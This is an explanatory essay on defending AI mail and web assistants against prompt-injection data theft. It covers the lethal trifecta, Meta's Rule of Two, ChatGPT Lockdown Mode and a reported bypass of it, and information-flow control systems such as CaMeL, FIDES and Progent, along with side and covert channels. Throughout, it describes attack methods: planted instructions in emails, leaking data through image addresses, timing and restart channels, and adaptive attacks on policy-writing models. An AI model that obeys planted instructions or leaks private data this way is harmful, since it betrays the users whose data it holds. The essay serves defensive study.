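If nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse planted instructions, a developer can plan for the times when it obeys them. The best-known version of this argument is Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), published days after EchoLeak became public. The trifecta is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, and an attacker needs all three. If a developer removes any one of them, the theft fails whatever the model does.

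Willison lists 17 affected products and tools from April 2023 to June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

Willison wrote in 2025 that a model told by a web page to email out private data had a "very good chance" of doing it. This is less likely with newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which resist almost all known attacks. But a skilled attacker with many tries can still get through, so the case for removing a capability still holds.

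The danger also arises when users combine tools that are harmless on their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, makes this easy, and no single vendor oversees the result. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

### When a reply counts as communicating outward

An assistant that can't send mail or open web pages can still have an outward channel. Willison's definition includes loading an image or "even providing a link for a user to click". A reply can leak data if an outsider can observe some effect of it. Plain text that stays on the user's screen has no such effect, but when the client displays an image from an outside server, it sends that server a request. The outward channel in the Superhuman attack was therefore partly in the client, and a developer who checked only the assistant's tools would have missed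 it.

Links are a harder case because they need a click, but Willison's strict reading makes sense, since the attacker can influence the text that persuades the user to click. The same reply can be safe in a mail program and unsafe in Telegram, which previews links automatically. If the assistant posts its answer in a channel that the attacker can read, the text can leak data without any link.

### Meta's Rule of Two

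Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule that October. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

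If a task needs all three in the same context, a person must approve what the agent does, or the developer must supply another reliable check. Meta's rule also covers changing state, such as deleting a file or altering a record, so it applies to sabotage as well as theft. That addition makes no difference to an assistant that only reads and replies.

A read-and-reply email assistant has properties A (untrusted input) and B (access to private data) as soon as it reads incoming mail alongside the rest of the inbox. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an assistant called Email-Bot to forward private messages with its sending tool. Removing that tool does not remove C (the ability to change state or communicate externally) if the assistant displays outside images. Meta's diagram of the rule includes data sent to an attacker "through web requests or tool calls" under C, and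 loading an outside image causes a web request. The assistant drops to two properties only when the client blocks every route by which a reply could reach an outsider.

Meta also accepts controls that limit a property without removing it. Its hypothetical travel assistant may search the web and see the user's personal details, but it can open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it constructed. The user must also confirm any booking or payment.

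Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, called the rule the best practical advice available, but objected to the label "safe" that Meta's diagram gave every pair of properties. He pointed out that an agent with A and C can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can act freely only where nothing important is at stake. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Meta also warns that a design with two properties can fail if the user approves a request without reading it.

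### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT has a setting, Lockdown Mode, that restricts outward communication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal and small-business accounts.

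OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, gives these restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them and can't retrieve images from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research, which produces long reports from many sources | Off |
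| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse; users can still upload them |

The browsing restriction works because the request never leaves OpenAI's network. The restriction on images in replies follows the same reasoning. OpenAI doesn't list ordinary links among the features that Lockdown Mode switches off, but the mode runs on top of the company's existing protections against leaks through web addresses.

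Lockdown Mode treats connected apps differently depending on the account. On personal and small-business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. It also disables ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything that an attacker could see. It considers reading from a trusted app less likely to leak data, but warns that the app can still supply the data an attacker wants to steal.

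OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep out planted instructions, which can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that no data will leak, because permitted apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques still pose a risk. The mode doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or network access in Codex.

Willison (2026) welcomed the design because it restricts the outward channel with fixed rules rather than an AI reviewer, which an attacker might persuade to let data through. But Willison also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

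The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point, a security company, got round the restrictions through a feature that previews web pages inside a chat. OpenAI had isolated the preview from the rest of the program, but a pop-up window could escape that isolation. In the desktop app, this let an attacker steal chat messages without any action by the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. Withholding a capability gives a firm guarantee only if the developer finds every feature that provides it.

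### A mail assistant with one part removed

How much usefulness the assistant loses depends heavily on which part the developer removes. Suppose the purchasing manager from the earlier example still wants a summary of the week's mail about a supplier's offer.

The developer could remove untrusted content by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, which is one of Meta's options for Email-Bot. The assistant could then use private files, show pictures and send replies. But it would skip mail from new suppliers, job applicants and first-time customers, who send much of the mail that people want help with. The filter is also hard to get right, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message, and even the manager's own sent mail quotes the messages it answers. The developer would have to trace who wrote each passage.

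Removing access to private data defeats the purpose of most mail assistants, since the inbox is itself private data. A narrower restriction could work, in which the assistant opens a single email from a stranger in a session with no other mail, memory or personal details. Instructions planted in the email could then expose little beyond the email itself. The user could get the email summarised or translated, but couldn't ask how an offer in it compares with last year's contract. If the assistant later combined several such summaries with private mail, text influenced by the attacker would again be in the same session as private data.

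This approach suits web research better. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", in which ChatGPT's agent works without the user's credentials. Willison considers it a smart and well-tested pattern. The user can send the agent to unfamiliar sites, but it can't look anything up in the user's accounts.

Removing outward communication lets the assistant read the whole inbox and compare the stranger's offer with last year's contract. The manager loses pictures from outside servers, clickable links, live web searches and automatic sending. Some of these losses are mild, such as clickable links, because the manager can follow a link from the original email, where its address contains nothing the assistant added. Others matter more, such as the ability to check today's price on the supplier's website. Willison considers outward communication by far the easiest of the three to restrict without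 making the assistant much less useful, and that seems right for summarising mail.

A less restrictive version lets the assistant draft messages but has the manager approve each one before it goes out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that requiring approval to send a message doesn't prevent disclosure by another permitted path. A mail program that asks before sending a draft but loads images while displaying it has this weakness.

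The attacker keeps some influence even when the channel is completely closed. A planted email could make the summary say that the supplier has new bank details, and the manager might pay the wrong account. Meta classifies misinformation in a reply as a less serious result of prompt injection and leaves it outside the rule. The manager may also copy the summary into a message to someone else, and the developer can't prevent that by removing a capability from the assistant.

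### Choosing for each task

The main objection is that people want all three capabilities together. Meta describes a useful Email-Bot as one that reads new mail from anyone, searches the old inbox and sends replies. It concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as an agent working in the background with nobody there to approve its actions. OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional, which suggests that it expects most users to find the mode too restrictive. OpenAI also warns in its enterprise guide that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. If a company disables web access in its approved assistant, employees may paste confidential mail into another one.

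Defenders reply that people rarely need all three properties at once. Meta's rule applies to each session, so an assistant can have a different pair of properties for each task. The purchasing manager could research the supplier online in a session without access to mail, then compare the offers in another session without access to the web. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. The agent browses first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens private data. Instructions from a web page may still be in its context, but they can no longer make it send anything out.

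The assistant should go online before it reads the mail, because afterward it could put the manager's highest price into a web address. To browse again, it would need a fresh context. Memory can undo that separation by carrying private text, or an attacker's instructions, from one session into another. OpenAI lists this kind of lasting influence among the failures that companies should test for. A developer who relies on separate sessions therefore also has to restrict memory, which Lockdown Mode leaves unchanged.

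Someone also has to choose the settings. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* notes that users can turn Lockdown Mode off for individual conversations when they need more features. This is convenient, but people may turn it off just when a task mixes private files with live web pages. A planted instruction could even make the assistant suggest turning it off, for instance by saying that a chart won't load otherwise. Willison similarly argued that Atlas unfairly expects almost all of its users to make security decisions.

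Software could make the choice instead. A mail program can detect when it is about to add a stranger's message to a context that contains private data, and could disable images and links from then on. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends limiting an agent's access to what the task needs and pausing for approval when the task requires more. But a single newsletter in the inbox would still put the whole session under the strictest settings, even if the answer used nothing from it. Information-flow control (IFC) applies the same idea more finely by labeling individual pieces of data and blocking only forbidden flows.

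## The case for tracking data and blocking forbidden flows

In information-flow control, labels travel with the data. When the assistant combines several pieces of data, software outside the model works out a label for the result and checks it before the result can leave by any route. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists three systems from 2025 that apply it to AI agents.

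### Who may read the answer

Denning's model is a lattice, which consists of a set of labels, an order that determines which flows are legal, and a way to join any two labels into one at least as strict as both. The simplest lattice has two labels, public and secret. A more useful label for an office document is its reader set, the people allowed to read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, join two reader sets by keeping only the people who appear in both. An answer can then go only to people who may read every source it used.

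Suppose Ana and Ben may read a salary file, while Ana and Chen may read a hiring plan. Ana asks the assistant whether the plan fits the salary budget. The answer uses both files, so its label is

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Chen} = {Ana}.

A destination is legal only if everyone who can read what arrives there belongs to that set.

| Where the text would go | Who could read it there | Result |
|---|---|---|
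| Ana's screen | Ana | Allowed |
| A chat that Ana shares with Ben | Ana and Ben | Refused, because Ben may not read the plan |
| An outside server, in an image address | Whoever runs the server | Refused |
| The company's image server, in an image address | Staff who can read the server's logs | Refused, unless Ana is the only one |

The software refuses to load the outside image because the model wrote its address after reading both files. It does so whatever the site's reputation, and it doesn't have to recognise a planted instruction or find a salary in a scrambled address. This is stricter than OpenAI's index check, which lets the model load an image from any address that was already public.

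The reader-set test also blocks requests from people who aren't authorised to see the data. If Ben asks the same question, the answer would appear on his screen, so the software refuses. Even a model with a backdoor can't change the labels, because the software keeps them outside the model.

The drawback is that labels tend to get stricter as a conversation goes on. Nobody can say precisely which passages in a model's context influenced a sentence, so Costa and colleagues' basic method gives each reply the joined label of the whole context. If Ana next asks for a salary figure to share with Ben, the software refuses, even though the figure is unrelated to the hiring plan. Developers can label smaller units, such as single messages or the text from one website, but as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, the model processes all of them as one stream of tokens.

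### Trust and deliberate release

A second label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. Costa and colleagues use the two labels in two rules. The confidentiality rule is the reader-set test, and the integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Under the confidentiality rule alone, planted text can still steer the assistant, but it can't make the assistant send data to anyone outside the reader set.

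Sometimes the user wants to release data to someone outside the file's reader set. Ana, for example, may need to send the salary total to an outside accountant. This is called declassification, and an attacker would like to trigger it too. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to a command-line shell for AI agents, describes a compromise in which a transfer has to satisfy only one of the two rules. Data can then go to someone outside the reader set, but only if no untrusted content could have influenced the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

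Ana's request passes if the assistant has read only trusted files. It fails once a stranger's email is in the context, because that email might have supplied the accountant's address. A mail assistant reads strangers' emails constantly, so it would soon be unable to release anything. To avoid that, its designers have to keep those emails away from the part of the assistant that makes decisions.

### CaMeL

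CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the two. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with examples. In one example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

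1. **The planner writes a program.** This model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **The interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is ordinary software. It tags every value with its source and its permitted readers, and anything calculated from that value inherits the tags.
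3. **A quarantined model reads the notes.** This model has no tools. It returns only the values the program asked for, in a fixed format such as an email address.
4. **The interpreter checks each tool call.** Before sending the document, it runs a policy function that examines the tool, the inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Planted text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planner never reads it. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern (2023) had the two models but no tags, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter tags the address as coming from the notes. If the user doesn't already trust that address, the assistant can ask for approval.

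The split also limits what an attacker can reach. For the purchasing manager's summary, the planner would write a program that searches for mail about the supplier, passes it to the quarantined model and displays the result. A planted email couldn't make the program open the manager's other files. The highest price would be at risk only if it appeared in the messages the program had selected.

### FIDES

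CaMeL's planner has to plan for every branch of a task before it receives any data. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, instead keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses a tool, receives the result and then chooses the next tool. The software tracks the conversation's label and hides only results that would make the label stricter.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. With all of the design's features in use, FIDES would handle it as follows:

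1. The planner calls the mail tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only their names.
2. The planner has a separate model, which has no tools, check the variables for a meeting request. It requires a yes-or-no answer, and the software prevents the model from producing anything else.
3. The planner reads that answer. An attacker may have influenced it, but a yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction.
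4. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the meeting's details into another variable. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it, and the software inserts the contents after checking the labels.

FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers below choices from a fixed list, and those below free text. A developer can therefore let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action while refusing untrusted free text.

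Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks with planted instructions. Without label checks, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Adding the checks reduced both counts to zero. With the checks on, the hidden variables helped FIDES complete more tasks than the basic planner. The test did not cover the full design, because it left out constrained answers and hid only untrusted data.

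### SPA

Untrusted data can also cause harm long after it arrives. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent's memory has kept the account number but lost the label marking it as untrusted, the number looks like the agent's own data.

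SPA, which Girrens and Wang presented in August 2026, stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The planner receives only the description, which might identify the item as an invoice from Monday's request. If Tuesday's plan uses the invoice, the software retrieves the value with its original label, so the payment tool can reject an untrusted account number.

SPA also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including one for displaying text. A checker follows the labels through every step and both sides of every branch, and rejects the plan if a tool would receive data it shouldn't. The planner doesn't get a second try, so an attacker can't use rejections to steer it towards a plan that passes. CaMeLoT adds a similar check to CaMeL before the plan runs, but sends the planner an explanation of any failure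 so it can repair the plan.

On AgentDojo, four of 949 attacks succeeded against SPA without label checks, and none with them. Writing the plan in advance evidently provided most of the protection, and the checks blocked many legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang also built a version of the benchmark with several requests in a row, but they concede that its attacks hardly test delayed instructions. Even when they let later planners read the stored values, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

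### RTBAS and Progent

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop labels from becoming stricter than necessary. Before the model writes, a screening program estimates which parts of the conversation matter for the next step. The software combines only those parts' labels and blanks out any text with a stricter label than the result. If Ana asks only about salaries, for example, it can blank out the hiring plan and label the answer {Ana, Ben}. If the screening program makes a mistake, the model may lack information it needs, but it can't reveal the blanked-out text.

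If a tool call would break the rules, RTBAS asks the user to confirm that call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example of why the confirmation should cover the exact content. Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits any single message. A planted instruction makes the model send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the real reply is never sent.

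*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls without tracking where data came from. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. A rule might let the agent send chat messages only to Alice, for example. The model can propose new rules as the task develops. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether each proposal would permit anything new. If it would, the proposal needs approval, and the developer can have a person give it or automate it. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

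### The reply as a sink

The researchers designed all five systems for agents that use tools, and most of the systems pay little attention to the final reply.

| System | Treatment of the reply to the user |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | Checks tool calls but does not inspect the final text |
| FIDES | Labels the reply but does not check it by default |
| RTBAS | Labels the reply but checks only tool calls |
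| Progent | Neither labels nor checks the reply |
| SPA | Checks each displayed item and redacts any that breaks the display's rules |

These choices follow from what the researchers assumed about attackers. Zhong and colleagues assume that every attack works through the side effects of a tool call. Shi and colleagues place attacks on text output outside Progent's scope. Costa and colleagues treat replies as inconsequential, and they excluded attacks that only changed text when they recounted AgentDojo's results by hand. But they add that a developer can apply the rules to every action the planner takes, including the final reply. This would be a small change, because FIDES has already labelled the reply by then.

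The CaMeL paper excludes attacks whose only effect is on text, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that a summary could repeat a planted instruction to a person, who might then act on it. The exclusion is reasonable for a summary that only misleads, because such a summary sends no data out, but not for one that contains an image address. If the purchasing manager's client loads outside images, CaMeL's quarantined model could leak the price by putting it in such an address, without changing any step of the plan.

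SPA comes closest to closing this gap, but Girrens and Wang assume that displaying text has no external side effect. The purchasing manager is allowed to see the price, so an image address containing it would pass SPA's check, and the browser would then send the address to the attacker. The price is labeled correctly, but the list of readers mistakenly leaves out whoever runs the image server.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, has a rule that would fix this. If an operation has several recipients, the software must check each one as a separate sink. For a reply, the client would treat the visible text as going to the manager and each image address as going to whoever runs the server it points to. The client could check a link when someone clicks it. If the reply goes to Telegram, the service that fetches link previews is another recipient.

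A summary of a stranger's email is always untrusted, so a display that accepted only trusted text would redact the summary the manager had asked for. The developer therefore has to allow untrusted text on the screen and use reader sets, rather than the display's trust rule, to control what the client requests.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the main model never sees the private value. The software sends the real value to the user's terminal and gives the model a masked version, so the model can't copy a salary into an image address. The model can still write code that processes the hidden value, so the terminal would have to show the result as plain text.

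### Labels that start out wrong

The checks depend on accurate labels. Most designs label whatever the user types as trusted, but users paste in text from web pages and emails, and an instruction planted in that text would also count as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that in the deployed version of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Data can also lose its label when it passes through a tool. Zhong and colleagues describe an assistant with one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. If the assistant sends the user a private note and then reads it back, the note is now labeled public. The same can happen when one agent passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents by separating instructions from data and keeping the labels on data that moves between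 agents.

The FIDES test could not reveal mistakes of this kind. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. A company labelling its own mail doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. It could derive an email's reader set from the sender and recipients, as Costa and colleagues suggest, but a forwarded thread may contain text from people who are neither.

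Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden in a passage that Willison quotes, and it warns that users may tire of approving exceptions.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack, as Nasr and colleagues had done with model-based defences. The attack targeted rule-writing, the part of Progent that relies on a language model. It described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

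| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the test was small. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak, freely downloadable model, with eight user tasks in each category and three runs. The adaptive attack may also have been poor. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why the average fell. They did not try attacks that use a model's internal calculations or attacks that need only the tools Progent already allows.

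The office tasks are the most like a mail assistant's work, but no attack on them succeeded even without a defence, so they provide no evidence about Progent. In the example that Narisetty and colleagues traced, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments. The agent read a planted instruction to send an email but only provided the summary. The test did not include a request to add an image to the summary, which would have fitted the task much better.

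### Leaks through decisions

Labels follow data that the assistant copies, but its decisions can also reveal private data. Suppose it opens one public page if a salary is above a threshold and another otherwise. Neither address contains the salary, yet anyone who sees which page the assistant opened learns something about the salary. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, Costa and colleagues' term for protection against direct copying. An attacker who can observe the sequence of tool calls may still infer a limited amount of private information.

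The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system, as Narisetty and colleagues report. The first relies on an indirect link between private data and a visible action. Tallam and Miller illustrate this kind of leak with a program that requests the same harmless page as many times as a secret number, so the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. The second uses errors. If a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, whether it continues reveals one bit about the secret.

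Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two further gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first involves a step that doesn't run. For example, a program might start with a public note saying a customer is rich and change the note only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the note doesn't change, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, and an email that depends on the note can reveal that the balance is high. An outsider can't write CaMeL's plan, so this leak requires a compromised planner or one that happens to produce such a program. The second gap is in the ordinary code that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit, and because nothing tracks the restarts, repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

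Noninterference is a stricter standard that would rule out leaks through decisions. It requires that whatever an outsider can observe stays the same if the private data changes. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and proved a version of this property for every program in it, using software to check the proof. Under their version, a program can still leak information by whether it finishes. An agent they wrote in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

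Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for most agents, because an assistant that had read anything secret could then hardly use an outward-facing tool. Dongol raises a similar objection and gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the times its user is free. The replies have to depend on the private calendar, so noninterference would forbid them.

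Dongol instead compares the assistant with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys planted instructions. The real assistant passes if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one. If a planted email makes the assistant send the calendar, it still passes, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting, but it fails if the email also makes it send a password reset code.

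With this standard, Dongol proved that an assistant is secure if it gives up every tool an attacker could misuse through planted text before it first reads untrusted content, and never gets those tools back. The proof assumes that the plan is fixed in advance, that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. Giving up the tools just before opening a private file is too late if the assistant's memory already holds private data. A mail program that followed this rule would disable outside images before the first stranger's email entered the context, even if no private file was open.

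The result also depends on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact wording of a reply, and a planted instruction makes the model try to send a private value first. The software allows this only if the value matches the approved reply. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, because the same reply arrives either way. But if they match, the reply arrives one step early, so an attacker who can time it learns the private value.

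## The case that the channel can be narrowed but not closed

In Dongol's last example, an attacker learned a private value from the timing of a reply whose wording revealed nothing about it. Designers of shared computers faced similar leaks in the early 1970s, and two decades later some of them had concluded that practical systems would always have a few. Applied to AI assistants, this view holds that outsiders learn something whenever they can observe an output that depends on private data. A developer who accepts it measures how much information can leak and decides how much to tolerate.

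### Lampson's bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The owner must not see the data but needs a copy of the bill, and the service can hide data in the amount. For example, charging 37 cents instead of 36 could mean yes instead of no. Lampson noted that wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

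Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To cut it to zero, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the owner will see. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can only refuse the job, much as companies buy goods with purchase orders.

Lampson kept the term covert channel for things that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the computer, which other programs can detect. The operating system could mask the load by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses, but this might take a lot of computing resources. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead, which would take fewer.

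With an AI assistant, the person who planted the email takes the owner's place, and the bill is whatever that person can observe. The client can mask some of this by showing the same company logo with every reply, so that the image request reveals that someone opened a reply but nothing about the mail. The client can't mask the answer itself, because a user who could determine the answer in advance would have no reason to ask. The wording is harmless while only the purchasing manager reads it, but it can leak data once the manager forwards it to the supplier.

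### What noninterference would require

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, would close the channel. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue lecture slides on their paper, describes their model as a machine that changes state in response to operations and produces outputs. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would leave the second group's outputs unchanged.

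For an assistant, let view(*s*, *p*) be what an outsider sees when the private data is *s* and everything else is *p*. Noninterference requires that, for any two possible values *s* and *s′* of the private data,

view(*s*, *p*) = view(*s′*, *p*).

Suppose Ben, who isn't allowed to read the hiring plan, asks whether his team will get a new member this year. A truthful answer depends on the plan, so it violates noninterference, as the meeting-time replies in Dongol's example did. The assistant could satisfy noninterference only by giving the same reply under every plan, such as a refusal.

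Weaker definitions permit the flows that a task needs. *AgentSecBench* (2026) lets a policy specify the information an agent may use, such as a document the user is allowed to have summarised. Untrusted text must then make almost no difference to whether the agent does something forbidden. Dongol's standard also permits such flows, but an assistant that refuses every tool call passes it, so developers have to check separately that the assistant still completes its tasks. The standard also doesn't measure how much information gets out.

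### Counting the bits

If an outsider sees one of *n* possible outcomes, that observation carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among 64 images at most six. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this to limit leaks from a model given hostile instructions. Software converts whatever the model writes into one of a fixed set of outputs, D, so each message carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. Counting one extra outcome makes sense because sending nothing can also be a signal.

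The limit holds no matter how much private data the model has read or how cleverly it encodes that data. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) bases a design for AI agents on this theorem. One agent can read private files but has no network access, while a second has network access but can't read the files. The second agent does research and returns a menu of options, and the first replies only with the number of its choice. If the purchasing manager's private agent picked one of 16 suppliers this way, it would leak at most four bits. The menu must make sense without any private data, because wording derived from private files would count as additional leakage. Eisenach and colleagues, who work at Amazon, have not yet implemented this part of their system.

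They would also have the software track, for each kind of private data, how much the assistant has read and how much it has sent since then. The leak can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. An assistant that has read 64 bytes of payroll data and then sent 100 bytes in two requests has leaked at most 64 bytes of that data. A developer can therefore limit a leak by giving the assistant less to read, even without changing what it may send.

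But some secrets are small. A six-digit login code is one of a million possibilities, so it contains log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. The table shows how many choices it would take to convey the code if the outsider sees each choice in order.

| Options each time | Bits per choice | Choices needed for the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 64 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |

Three choices among 64 options allow 262,144 combinations, which would narrow the code to about four candidates. A fourth raises that to 16.8 million, more than enough to identify the code.

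The developer has to count every outcome an outsider can distinguish, and there may be far more of these than items on a list. If one reply can show any selection from 64 images, there are 2⁶⁴ possible selections, so the reply could carry 64 bits, enough for three login codes. An outsider who can't tell the order of four image requests learns less. There are only 635,376 ways to pick four different images from 64, slightly too few to represent each of a million possible login codes.

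Narrowing the channel slows the attacker down. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) describes experiments on seven language models in which the number of queries an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the information each reply leaked. Halving the leak would therefore double the number of queries. Revealing the model's reasoning or its internal scores for possible next words added about half a bit per query, which reduced the median number of queries needed to break a model's safety rules from thousands to tens.

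### Tolerable rates

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1980s standard for evaluating secure computers, set out how fast a covert channel could be. It classed anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treated rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also called for systems to be able to record the use of channels that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The standard allowed some leakage because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users.

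*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) illustrates that conflict with a payroll database. The unclassified part records hours worked and resets them each week, once the secret part confirms that it has calculated everyone's pay. The secret part could signal to the unclassified part by varying how long it takes to confirm. A known fix is to send an empty confirmation immediately. But that confirmation doesn't show whether the secret part received the request, so the system may delete the hours before the secret part reads them. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, concluded that many practical high-security systems could never eliminate covert channels completely.

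The Orange Book's limits protect large files better than login codes. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte file would take about three months to leak, but a login code would take 20 seconds. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the code would leak in under three and a half minutes, possibly before it expired.

Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel can leak a short message even if its long-run rate is zero. For example, suppose the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate approaches zero as the message gets longer, yet the first four bits arrive after only 15 units. A channel that sends 100 bits at once, which could carry five login codes, and then only noise also has a long-run rate of zero. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which takes account of a message's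 length and how accurately it arrives.

*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a sustained leak can. A mailbox is vulnerable to both kinds of leak, since it may hold a password reset code as well as ten years of contracts.

### Adding randomness to the answer

A limit on capacity restricts how many different things an outsider can see. Differential privacy instead makes the output partly random, so that nothing the outsider sees depends much on any one protected item. Let *M* be the assistant, *D* a context that contains the item, and *D′* the same context without it. For every set *S* of possible replies, the assistant must satisfy

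Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, the item has no effect on the replies, which amounts to noninterference for that item.

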